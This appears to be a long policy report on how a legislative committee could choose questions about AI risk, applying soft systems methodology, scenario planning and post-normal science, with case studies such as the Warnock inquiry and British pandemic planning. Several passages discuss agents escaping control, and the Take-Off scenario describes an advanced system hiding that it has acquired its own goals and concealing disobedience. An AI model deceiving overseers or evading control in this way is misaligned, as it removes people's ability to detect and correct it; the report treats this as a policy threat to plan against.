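From a national security worldview, the definition might be: *a system owned by the government to find and contain agents that escape control, by monitoring the most capable ones wherever they run, in order to protect the country from sabotage and attack.*

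A member concerned with democratic accountability might write: *a system owned by the legislature to keep agents' decisions under the authority of people who answer to the public, by making a named person responsible for each task that an agent takes on, in order to let citizens challenge those decisions.*

| Element | Product safety | National security | Democratic accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
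| Customers (who gains or loses) | Users gain; developers whose agents fail the tests lose | The public gains; AI companies lose some secrecy | People affected by agents' decisions gain; managers and officials lose some freedom to delegate |
| Actors (who does the work) | Developers' test teams, outside testers, inspectors | Security services, companies' security staff, computing providers | Named managers and officials, auditors, courts |
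| Transformation (what changes) | Unchecked agents become agents that have passed tests or stay off the market | Agents that only their developers can observe become agents that the government can observe and shut down | Decisions for which nobody answers become decisions that a named person must explain and can reverse |
| Worldview (what makes this sensible) | Loss of control is a defect, and developers can find defects before sale | An agent out of control threatens the state, whether or not anyone has sold it | People have lost control if they cannot challenge a decision, even when the agent did what its owner wanted |
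| Owner (who could stop the activity) | The regulator | The head of government | The legislature |
| Environmental constraints (what people must accept) | Tests take place in artificial conditions; companies guard trade secrets | Much of the evidence is secret; some agents run abroad | Agents act faster than people can review their work; companies can keep many decisions private |

Each worldview leads to a different question for the inquiry:

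- **Product safety:** can tests before release show whether an agent will obey people in ordinary use?
- **National security:** could the government detect and stop an agent that had escaped its developer's control, even if the developer had never released it?
- **Democratic accountability:** which decisions have companies and public bodies handed to agents without anyone who can explain or reverse them?

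An inquiry into one of these questions could easily miss what the others would reveal. A product regulator would never examine an agent that a company uses only on its own premises, but that agent could be the most important case for national security. An agent that carried out a company's orders perfectly would pass most safety tests, but it would still fail on accountability if it cut off thousands of people's benefits and nobody could tell them why.

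The committee would also need different witnesses and powers for each question. It could investigate product tests largely in public, with help from engineers. It would have to hear some of the national security evidence in private and might not get access to all of it. On accountability, it would probably learn more from government contracts and appeal records than from AI researchers.

Other people with the same three worldviews might well write different root definitions. Checkland and Poulter expect this and ask only that a model be defensible, meaning that its author can trace every part to the root definition.

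### From a model to an agreed question

The group turns each root definition into an activity model by listing the activities the transformation would require, usually between five and nine, and drawing arrows to show which depend on which. It then adds a way to monitor the whole. Checkland and Poulter recommend three measures, which they illustrate with a headache pill. The pill is efficacious if the headache goes away and efficient if it works quickly and cheaply. It is effective if taking it was good for the patient's health, and it may not have been if the headache was a symptom of something worse. Similarly, a testing scheme for AI agents could keep every failing agent off the market at a reasonable cost and still not make people safer, if the most dangerous agents never went on sale.

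The group next uses the model to ask questions about what happens now. The product safety model might produce these:

| Activity in the model | Question about the present situation |
|---|---|
| Agree what counts as disobeying people | Do developers, testers and users mean the same thing by it? |
| Identify agents that are close to release | Does a developer have to tell anyone? |
| Design the tests | Who designs them, and could an agent recognise that it was in a test? |
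| Run the tests | How much access do outside testers get? |
| Approve the agent or hold it back | Who decides, and can anyone overrule the decision? |
| Collect reports of failures in use | Would a user know where to send one? |
| Repair or recall agents that fail | Can a developer withdraw an agent that customers have already copied? |

A model that only describes current practice is no use for this comparison, because it would set current practice against itself. Checkland and Poulter recall a distribution manager who kept modelling how the department already worked. They also warn against working mechanically through every cell of the comparison table, and suggest concentrating on the questions that provoke a reaction. In their experience, groups find it hardest to say how they would know whether an activity was succeeding.

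The discussion is meant to end in an accommodation, a version of the situation that people with different worldviews can live with. Many writers wrongly describe the method's aim as consensus, which Checkland and Poulter regard as rare except on trivial matters. They illustrate accommodation with the British miners' strikes of the 1970s. The miners' union and the Coal Board were in open conflict over pay, but union members still went down every mine each day to keep the pumps running, because both sides would have lost any mine that flooded.

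The AI committee might reach an accommodation by agreeing to ask who would notice if an agent acted against instructions, who could stop it, and how long that would take. Members interested in product safety could investigate testing and recalls, and those interested in national security could ask about unreleased agents. Members interested in accountability would learn which people are responsible. All of them would give something up, since the inquiry would not decide whether agents need a licence, whether the security services need new powers, or which decisions agents should never be allowed to make.

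Any change from the discussion has to be desirable in light of the models and feasible for the people concerned, given their history and politics. Checkland and Poulter distinguish changes to structures, procedures and attitudes. Structures are the easiest to change by order. British governments, for example, had reorganised the National Health Service more than 20 times since 1948. New procedures take more thought, and nobody knows a reliable way to change attitudes. The committee's own action, adopting a question and calling witnesses, is small, but the same distinction will apply to its later recommendations.

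### What the evidence supports

Most of the evidence for soft systems methodology comes from people who used it and then assessed their own work. In *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods*, Midgley, Cavana and colleagues (2013) reviewed how researchers justify their claims for this and similar methods. They found that the evidence usually came from a single case and was often only the researcher's own reflections. Very few studies compared methods or looked across cases by different researchers.

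One of the exceptions, by Beierle and Cayford, compared 239 cases of public participation. Intensive processes such as mediation workshops achieved more than public meetings. Soft systems workshops are also fairly intensive, so Midgley and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about them, but Beierle and Cayford did not examine such methods separately.

Better evidence is hard to collect. A workshop's result depends on the facilitator's skill and on how well the participants get on, and researchers can seldom find two situations similar enough to compare. Laboratory volunteers have nothing at stake, so they may not behave as people do in a real conflict. Midgley and colleagues designed a questionnaire to make comparisons easier, with 14 questions about what a workshop achieved and 13 about what might have gone wrong. Participants fill it in straight after the workshop, so it can't show whether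 a policy later worked.

A workshop can go well and still lead to a poor result. *Evaluating soft OR* (operational research; Connell, 2001) describes the design of an information system for community health care in the south and west of England. An approach based on soft systems methodology seemed to define the problem successfully, but the implementation seemed to fail. Connell also found that earlier evaluations often did not distinguish success in defining a problem from success in acting on it. The AI committee should judge the two separately, asking first whether the new wording improved the inquiry and later whether the inquiry improved any decision.

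Public bodies have used all or part of the method. Checkland and a colleague applied it to contracts in the National Health Service. Hindle worked with an English local authority that was considering whether its main purpose should be the well-being of local people. The group modelled an authority with only that purpose and compared the model with what the real authority did.

Kerr's soft systems study of female entrepreneurs used few of Checkland's steps. About 30 women took part in focus groups and about 40 in a later workshop, and software showed which difficulties they tended to mention together. The resulting map resembled a rich picture, but the study had no root definitions or CATWOE. The study still suggested why a narrow description of a problem can mislead. For example, subsidised childcare might do little for a woman who has no transport to reach it. Kerr did not test whether any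 policy based on the map would work.

Kerr also cites a case from Shaldon, on the English coast, where the Environment Agency was planning for floods from the sea. Residents pointed out that the real problem was rainwater running off the land and sewers too small to carry it. The case is a good argument for consulting the people affected, though officials could do that without Checkland's models.

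None of these works reports an evaluation of the method in AI policy, so the committee would have to rely on experience in other fields, most of it described by enthusiasts. The committee might still try a workshop or two, since these would take days and an inquiry into the wrong question could waste months.

### Does the method favour those in charge?

In the 1980s, researchers who became known as critical systems thinkers argued that earlier systems methods were naive about power. Soft systems methodology is open to this criticism because it looks for changes that are feasible in a particular culture, and powerful people strongly influence what is feasible. In one of Checkland and Poulter's own cases, their first work in the National Health Service in the early 1970s, no change to a hospital could go ahead without the support of its senior doctors. Patients who wanted something those doctors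 opposed would presumably have had to go without. An accommodation also gives an effective veto to anyone content with things as they are.

Checkland and Poulter have a partial answer. Analysis Three examines power explicitly, and Analysis One requires the analyst to list other issue owners as well as whoever commissioned the study. They contrast this approach with the view of a senior manager at RAND, who said that an analyst should serve a decision-maker who legitimately holds power. In their view, that would reduce the analyst to a servant of the powerful and exclude other worldviews.

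This is a better answer to the complaint that the method ignores power than to the complaint that it favours the powerful. An analyst can describe exactly who holds power and still recommend only what those people will accept. The analyst also draws up the list of issue owners and can leave people off it.

Some researchers therefore begin by examining whose views and which issues a study would exclude, which they call boundary critique. Sydelko, Midgley and Espinosa (2020), in *A Systemic Intervention Approach to Designing Interagency Responses to Wicked Problems*, combined it with a related mapping method in a project on drug crime and gangs in Chicago. Local, regional and federal agencies reached enough common understanding to begin designing a joint organisation. The project is weak evidence that boundary critique protects people with little power, because it is a single case and the participating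 agencies all worked against drug trafficking.

The AI committee could reduce the danger by inviting outside groups to write their own root definitions instead of having staff write them. People who have lost benefits because of an automated decision might define loss of control in a way that neither engineers nor officials would think of. If the committee then chose another definition, it could publish theirs and explain its choice.

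### The Warnock committee on embryo research

Britain's inquiry into embryo research faced the kind of dispute for which Checkland designed soft systems methodology, though it did not use the method. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. No country had a law on the subject. In July 1982 the British government set up a 16-member committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian, according to the government's statement in Hansard, the record of Parliament (*HC Deb 18 July 1984 vol 64 cc203-4W*, 1984). The most senior scientist was the biologist Anne McLaren.

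Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* reconstructs the committee's reasoning from official files that came to light in 2016. The committee supported IVF but was divided over research on embryos. Members of the public who wrote in were much more hostile. By November 1983 the committee had counted eight letters in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. People who write to an inquiry are not a cross-section of the public, but Warnock had good reason to expect opposition.

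Members agreed early on not to try to settle when life begins, which they regarded as "a matter of belief as much as science". They asked instead what moral status an embryo should have, and so how much protection the law should give it. An official paper then broke this down into practical questions. Should the law allow research at all? If so, should it stop after five or six days (when the embryo begins to implant in the womb), after 11 or 12 days (when implantation ends), or after 14 days? Who would have to consent, and did Britain need a new body to license the work? Franklin points out that these questions were about what the law should allow, and were worded to avoid "moral" and "ethical".

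In December 1983 the committee chose 14 days. McLaren had explained that most cells in a very early embryo go on to form the placenta and membranes. At about two weeks a line called the primitive streak appears in the small group of cells that will become the fetus, and until about then the embryo can still divide into twins. Warnock wanted the law to specify a number of days because anyone could count them, while scientists could argue about which stage of development mattered most.

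The outcome was an accommodation in Checkland's sense. Seven of the 16 members dissented on some aspect of embryo research, and when the House of Lords debated the report in October 1984, the government said it did not expect consensus on every recommendation (Hansard, *HL Deb 31 October 1984 vol 456 cc524-31*, 1984). Warnock later described the aim as a policy that was "if not right then at least all right" for as many people as possible. Parliament wrote the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 after six more years of public argument, during which Warnock and McLaren lobbied almost constantly. Franklin and Jackson (2024), in *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, call the rule the de facto global standard.

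Warnock's committee also had an advantage that an AI committee may lack, because its 14-day limit banned only work that scientists could not yet do. Human embryos then survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*. Limits on AI agents, by contrast, might cost developers money from the first day.

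Critics said that the committee had left out the most important question, which was when life begins. People who believed that an embryo was sacred from fertilisation could still argue for a ban, since the committee did ask whether to allow any research. But their main reason carried little weight once the committee had set that question aside. Critics also attacked the 14-day limit as arbitrary and called the distinction between an early embryo and the "embryo proper" spurious.

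Franklin's files give some support to the worry about power. Warnock told officials privately that she had no personal objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, though she accepted that public feeling required a limit. The officials thought it would be wrong to steer the committee, but in Franklin's reading their papers marked out a path for the members who favoured research. One paper included a diagram that gave the most prominence to the stage at which the "embryo proper" appears. Checkland and Poulter list the authority to write a meeting's minutes among the sources of power to look for in Analysis Three, and background papers surely belong on that list too.

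Franklin rejects the charge that the 14-day limit is arbitrary, arguing that a law needs a clear line and Parliament can move it later. She instead criticizes the committee for making a social choice look like a biological fact. Its secretary, Jenny Croft, said in 2008 that "there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special", and called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous". Franklin thinks future laws could be based openly on the principles most members shared: that research should go ahead for the good of society, within a limit that people could understand and the state could enforce.

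The case supports some steps of soft systems methodology more than others. Warnock's committee reworded its question and looked for an answer that people with opposing worldviews could live with, and the resulting law has lasted. Later British decisions on embryo research also went more smoothly than comparable ones in Germany and the United States, though those countries differ from Britain in many other ways. The committee worked without root definitions or CATWOE, which suggests a capable group may not need them. People who wanted a ban would not call the result a success.

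An AI committee could take a similar approach to loss of control. It could set aside whether AI agents truly have goals of their own and ask what a developer should have to show before an agent may work without supervision. It would then need a limit as easy to check as a count of days, and it should state how much of that limit comes from evidence and how much is a choice about acceptable risk.

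## Testing the questions against different futures with scenario planning

In its compromise question, the committee would ask who would notice if an AI agent acted against instructions. This assumes that somebody could notice, which may be true of agents in 2026 but not in 2030. Scenario planning can expose assumptions like this by testing a question against several possible futures.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

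In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow, so that officials would think about events they preferred not to imagine. He called these accounts scenarios. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, adapted the technique for business. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and the price of oil rose roughly fourfold within months. Wack's team had already warned Shell's managers that producers would soon have the power and motive to restrict supply.

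Wack wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that his team's earliest scenarios at Shell had changed nothing, because they only set out uncertainties that managers already knew about. Managers paid attention once the scenarios contradicted what they believed about the oil market. Shell's planners are the main source for this account, so it is weak evidence that scenarios made the company more successful.

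### How the British government built its AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, quickly prepared five scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with contributions from more than 70 experts. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes them. The office explains its method most fully in the report that replaced them, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

The office began by choosing five critical uncertainties, or factors that greatly affect the outcome and cannot currently be predicted: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Combining these outcomes gives 32 possible futures.

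The office then compared each outcome with every other and eliminated the combinations that did not make sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a narrative for each, assuming no new action by the British government so that officials could add a policy and consider what difference it would make.

Comparing outcomes in pairs saves a great deal of work, since there are only 40 pairs to check. But ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 possible futures, so one wrong judgement excludes a quarter of them by mistake.

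The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method, and its published reasons for excluding some futures show how debatable such judgements can be. It reduced the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no factors to about ten types of scenario. It ruled out futures in which the United States and China enter an all-out AI race before AI can automate AI research, because it considered them unrealistic. It also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered these less relevant to policymakers, though not unlikely.

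The British office likewise left largely favourable futures out of its first set. The number of harmful scenarios in either collection therefore reflects how people chose the scenarios more than what is likely to happen.

### The five scenarios of June 2026

The 2026 update made job loss a separate uncertainty, since firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI is substantially better than in mid-2026.

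| Scenario | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios follow three trajectories of AI capability. On the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In Slow Burn, legal, social and safety concerns limit what organisations let AI do, so it adds little to economic growth and displaces few workers. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but freely downloadable models are nearly as good as the best private ones. Attackers there generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of their systems.

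On the middle trajectory, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the Augmented Growth scenario, people still supervise most of its work, many new jobs appear, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In the Transformation Economy scenario, firms replace staff with AI, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

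Take-Off is the only scenario on the fastest trajectory. From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Governments and companies neglect safety in an arms race, and the most advanced system hides that it has acquired its own goals.

### The OECD's four rates of progress

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a simpler set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only the progress of the most advanced AI, which stalls, slows, continues at its current pace or accelerates. The nine technical experts interviewed for the paper mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but all nine thought a wide range of futures plausible.

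One input was the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length had been doubling about every seven months. In the scenario where progress continues, the doubling time stays the same. In the slowing scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the accelerating scenario, each takes 10% less time.

These modest differences grow very large over time. If the first doubling takes seven months, then after five years the tasks would be about 30 times as long in the slowing scenario and nearly 400 times as long in the continuing one. In the accelerating scenario, the same calculation gives a figure in the hundreds of thousands, which has little practical meaning, and Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at tasks of one month. They describe the 10% as relatively arbitrary. With 30% instead, the accelerating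 scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% in 2034.

The OECD's set of scenarios includes one that the British set lacks, in which AI hardly improves. But the OECD's set is less useful for choosing among the committee's questions, because several of them depend on who controls AI and how people use it.

### The committee's eight questions in five futures

The next table compares the eight questions with the British narratives. "Major" means that a narrative describes serious harm of that kind, "limited" means that it describes milder or mostly contained harm, and a dash means that it does not specifically mention the harm. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might change several of them.

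| Question | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in software and cryptography | Limited | Major | Limited | Limited | Major |
| Biological weapons | – | Major | – | – | Major |
| Loss of control over agents | Limited | Major | Limited | Limited | Major |
| Job displacement | Limited | Limited | Limited | Major | Major |
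| AI companions and children | Major | – | – | – | Major |
| Discrimination in automated decisions | – | – | – | – | – |
| Concentration of power | Limited | Limited | Limited | Major | Major |
| False information in elections | Major | Limited | – | – | – |

Four questions matter to some degree in every scenario: software weaknesses, loss of control, job displacement and concentration of power. The committee could begin work on any of them without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve. Biological weapons and AI companions appear in only two scenarios, and election interference is a major problem in only one.

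Loss of control is a major problem in the fastest scenario and in one of the two slowest. Both scenarios have weak security. So a committee member who doubts that AI will advance rapidly still has a reason to support an inquiry into agents. Young people come to depend on AI companions in both Slow Burn and Take-Off, which suggests that this harm doesn't require a further breakthrough.

If the committee dropped discrimination because its row in the table contains only dashes, it would be mistaking a gap in the scenarios for evidence that the harm is unlikely. The office says that its six uncertainties do not focus explicitly on effects on society, and that a point raised in one scenario may apply to all of them. Its first report even named measures against bias as one of a few steps likely to help in any good future.

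The scenarios can also improve a question the committee has already chosen. Asking who would notice a disobedient agent makes sense in Open Frontier, where rogue systems cause visible trouble. In Take-Off, however, the system conceals what it is doing, incidents look isolated, and repairs appear to work. The committee could therefore also ask how anyone would find out if an agent were hiding its disobedience.

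### Starting from the plan instead of the future

Scenario planners usually choose a few futures and examine how a plan performs in each. Robust decision making starts with the plan and searches for futures in which it fails. Robert Lempert (2020), who helped develop this method at RAND, lists several faults in scenarios that experts assemble by discussion. The scenarios can be biased or inconsistent, participants can wrongly believe they have understood one another, and the chosen futures may have little to do with the decision.

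Analysts first agree with decision-makers on the goals, the possible plans and the uncertainties. They run each plan through a computer model thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and use statistics to find the conditions that the failures have in common. Then they revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They look for a plan that performs reasonably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. Lempert (2016) describes a study of the Colorado River that tested water plans against 24,000 possible futures, using 26 measures of success that ranged from water supply to recreation.

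The committee has no comparable model of AI's effects on society, but it can apply the same reasoning on paper. Suppose it plans to ignore job displacement until it shows up in official statistics. If the statistics take nine months to show a change, an inquiry takes six months and a new law takes twelve, help will arrive 27 months after displacement begins. The plan works only if displacement takes longer than that to do serious harm. It would probably work in Slow Burn, but not in Transformation Economy, where large and sudden changes begin in 2029 and unemployment reaches recession levels by 2030.

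In this exercise, whether the plan fails depends on how fast jobs disappear as well as how many disappear in the end. Holding the inquiry now would save six of the 27 months, and passing a law in advance would save another twelve. The committee might therefore learn more by asking what support the government could authorise beforehand than by trying to improve its forecast of job losses.

Some researchers want governments to use robust decision making more widely for AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that policies built around a prediction tend to fail either because people cannot agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or because they trust the plan too much and it stops working when events turn out differently.

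In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at scenario planning for AI crises. They collected scenarios of four kinds: concentrated power, loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they varied three factors, such as whether somebody intended the harm, to get eight cases. They then rated whether particular government powers, such as the power to contain an AI system already in use, would help in each case.

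Mengesha and colleagues found that international action and the ability to mobilise institutions were useful under almost every rule for setting priorities. Loss of control was the hardest kind of crisis to prepare for, since one case needed 12 of the 13 powers they rated. For biological attacks and cyberattacks, governments could rely partly on existing institutions. The researchers treat these results as provisional because they rated only 13 of 65 powers and made the ratings themselves. Their approach could still help the committee distinguish questions about dangers that institutions are unprepared for from questions about dangers that existing institutions could handle.

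### Whether scenarios improve judgement

The experimental evidence on scenario planning is encouraging but mixed. In experiments published in 1993, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker asked business students to give ranges for uncertain quantities. They tended to give wider ranges after working with several scenarios. This was probably an improvement, because people usually make such ranges too narrow.

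Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that management students who had gone through scenario planning showed less framing bias. This is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, for example as losses instead of gains. The finding is relevant to a committee whose witnesses may describe the same facts as either a danger or an opportunity.

In a study published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested professional transport infrastructure planners rather than students. Scenarios did not consistently make these experts less confident. Their opinion of an investment rose if it suited the scenario they had considered and fell if it did not. Experts who used several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible investments. By the same logic, a committee that reads only Take-Off is likely to think more highly of whichever question matters most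 in that scenario.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a more serious problem, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After he had experts imagine detailed futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, they gave the possibilities probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Experts who were open to many ideas, and who usually forecast better than their colleagues, were especially prone to this error.

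A detailed story feels more plausible than a bare statement, but each added detail can only make it less likely. If there is a 30% chance that AI eliminates many office jobs, and a 40% chance that mass protests follow if it does, the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. A reader who vividly imagines the protests may still judge the whole story more than 30% likely. This effect may be stronger for dangers than for opportunities. When the Government Office for Science showed its first scenarios to members of the public, they found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

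Schoemaker and Tetlock describe two sides of the same effect. A vivid story can persuade people to consider a future they had dismissed, but it can also make them overestimate how likely that future is. The committee should therefore use scenarios to find weaknesses in its questions and ask for probabilities separately, preferably from forecasters who have not just spent a day discussing the scenarios. None of these experiments tested whether scenarios help a legislature choose better questions.

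### Scenarios without likelihoods

Neither the British office nor the OECD says how likely its scenarios are. The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside its report's scope, and Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great to assign probabilities. Sarma and colleagues defend this approach by comparing it with defence planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Instead, the planners look for situations that are plausible, serious and difficult to prepare for.

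Probabilities would also go out of date quickly. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. It is also unclear what a narrative's probability would refer to, since no narrative will come true in every detail and the British office expects the real future to combine elements of several. Forecasters could more sensibly give probabilities for the three trajectories of capability, because these exclude one another.

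People still make judgements about likelihood when scenarios have no stated probabilities. A committee that counts the scenarios in which a question matters treats each scenario as equally important, although experts chose the original five partly for their variety. A set of scenarios can also be lopsided. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning concerned terrorism, which skewed what the country prepared to do.

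When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only the three faster scenarios. This may have been reasonable, but it excluded Open Frontier, which a hospital system would have good reason to test itself against. In that scenario, criminals have the widest access to powerful models and cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure.

Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for the most demanding scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. Election interference is an exception in the committee's table, because it is most serious in Slow Burn, the mildest of the five futures. If the committee tested its questions only against Take-Off, it would probably miss it.

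As with estimates of catastrophe, members need to agree on how likely each trajectory is only if their disagreement would change which questions they choose. If a question is chosen only because some members think Take-Off is likely, the committee should say so when it explains its choice.

### How quickly AI scenarios go out of date

The OECD published its scenarios in February 2026 using evidence up to October 2025. In the stalled scenario, the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate levels off at twice the length then observed. The best figure the paper gives is 217 minutes, so the limit would be a little over seven hours. According to the British report, the evaluator METR had measured about 12 hours by the month of publication, which was already past the stalled scenario's limit for 2030. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which the Centre for Future Generations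 completed in April 2025, has a slow scenario in which models still make basic reasoning mistakes in 2026.

Parts of the British report were out of date within months too. At the lowest level of capability it considers, AI in 2030 can support scientific discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs on its own. In October 2026, four months after the report was published, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal model had found the central algorithm with no human input. The result overturned a long-standing assumption in computer science about how hard certain logic problems are. Slow Burn could still be right about jobs and adoption, but its assumption about capability no longer holds for mathematics.

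The upper end of the range also looks too cautious. In the Take-Off scenario, AI surpasses experts at nearly everything from 2029, but the AI Futures Project gives similarly capable AI about an even chance of arriving before 2028. The scenarios are meant to stretch officials' thinking, yet they omit an earlier arrival that some forecasters take seriously.

The most important gap in the 2026 set may be a scenario with highly capable AI and low adoption. Every scenario in which AI matches most people also has high adoption, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly while institutions change slowly. The office admits that high capability could coexist with low adoption. One of its original scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the office merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption. The committee could easily write the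 missing scenario itself. In such a future, job displacement might be modest for years while software weaknesses discovered by AI became urgent, because attackers can use AI before cautious organisations adopt it.

Scenarios about AI probably need checking every few months, which is much more often than governments usually revise them. The British office made its first set in 2023, published it formally in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. A committee can check whether events have ruled out any of the scenarios and whether a plausible new combination has appeared, without rewriting every narrative each time. It can also set triggers for a fuller revision.

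Documents show that officials have used these scenarios, but none of those documents identifies a law, budget or rule that would have been different without them. The British office says that departments across government regularly ask for its work and use it to test policies, and 13 government bodies contributed to the workshops for the update. The health department's project, the example the office describes in most detail, produced refined scenarios and a list of risks to consider. The OECD says its paper contributed to another report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

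The first British report recommended reducing bias, improving people's AI skills and cooperating with other countries, because these would help in any of its futures. These goals are sensible, but so broad that a minister could have chosen them without the scenarios. Testing a specific plan, as robust decision making requires, would give more specific advice.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

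British pandemic planning shows what can happen when officials rely on one scenario. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The 2017 edition estimated that influenza could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, while an outbreak of a new infectious disease might kill up to 100. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000.

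The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2011 plan was for influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so officials prepared mainly to treat the sick and cope with the dead.

Because of that assumption, officials did too little work on how to test large numbers of people, trace their contacts, control the borders or isolate those exposed. They also failed to examine properly how a lockdown would affect schools, the economy and vulnerable people. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers had to consider such measures within weeks.

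Planning for influenza was reasonable, because it had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and another remains likely. But officials were wrong to treat one version of one disease as a guide to all the others. They could have discovered this weakness without predicting a coronavirus by starting from the plan, as robust decision making does, and asking when it would be a mistake to let a virus spread. One such case is a deadly virus that spreads slowly enough for testing and isolation to contain it, at least until scientists develop a vaccine.

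More scenarios alone would not have been enough. In 2016 the government had already simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, which is caused by a coronavirus, in an exercise called Alice. Participants identified the need for work on quarantine and contact tracing, but the government had not acted on this adequately by 2020. The inquiry also criticised groupthink among advisers and a weak connection between the government's risk assessments and its plans for dealing with those risks.

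The inquiry's recommendations addressed both problems. It told the government to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and to assess a wider range. It also told the government to consider how one emergency might set off others, and how to prevent harm as well as respond to it. It called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings, and for "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official plans. It also proposed an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. These steps could plausibly help, but only another emergency could properly test them.

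Some old habits still affect how Britain handles AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the national security risk assessment requires an estimate of likelihood and excludes emerging risks more than two years away. It also treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than a possible emergency in itself. But the government has begun to examine what it could do in a crisis as well as which crises are likely. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and had a red team challenge the results for the first time.

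An AI committee could make the influenza mistake with any scenario that becomes too familiar. A committee that prepared only for a sudden loss of control over AI might neglect the slower harm to children who depend on AI companions, and one that considered only job losses might not ask who would repair a hospital's software after an attack. Before each of its three inquiries begins, the committee could have an outsider describe a future in which it chose the wrong question, and require a written answer.

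## Judging weak evidence with post-normal science

A committee that has tested its questions against several futures still has to decide how far to trust the evidence on each question. A briefing paper on AI agents might mention that one group of experts puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and that an AI model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The first figure is a judgement and the second comes from more than a thousand scored attempts at tasks, though they look equally solid in print. Post-normal science gives the committee a way to record such differences and to decide who should check the figures.

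### Three zones of expert advice

*Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) takes the word "normal" from the historian Thomas Kuhn, whose "normal science" is the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions. Scientists doing it share a set of methods, deal with uncertainty by habit and rarely need to discuss values. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought this routine was inadequate for problems such as rising sea levels. Researchers had too little data and relied on computer models that nobody could test, sometimes with experts' guesses as inputs. Yet coastal cities would have to start rebuilding long before the facts were known.

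The horizontal axis of their diagram is uncertainty about the whole system under study. The vertical axis is the decision stakes, meaning all the costs, benefits and values at issue for the people involved. Two arcs around the corner where both are low divide the diagram into three zones.

| Zone | Uncertainty | Decision stakes | Who judges the work | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Standard statistics can deal with it | Small, with an agreed purpose | Other researchers and those who use the result | Counting how often a hiring program rejects women |
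| Professional consultancy | Someone has to use skilled judgement | Larger, and tied to a client's needs | The client as well | Advising a hospital on which software flaws to repair first |
| Post-normal science | Close to ignorance, or about ethics | High, with conflicting purposes | Everyone with a stake | Assessing whether AI agents could escape human control |

A problem belongs in the outer zone if either uncertainty or the stakes are high. Discrimination in hiring belongs there because people disagree about fairness, even if researchers measure rejection rates precisely. Measuring those rates is still ordinary applied science, but the wider group decides what to measure and what the result means.

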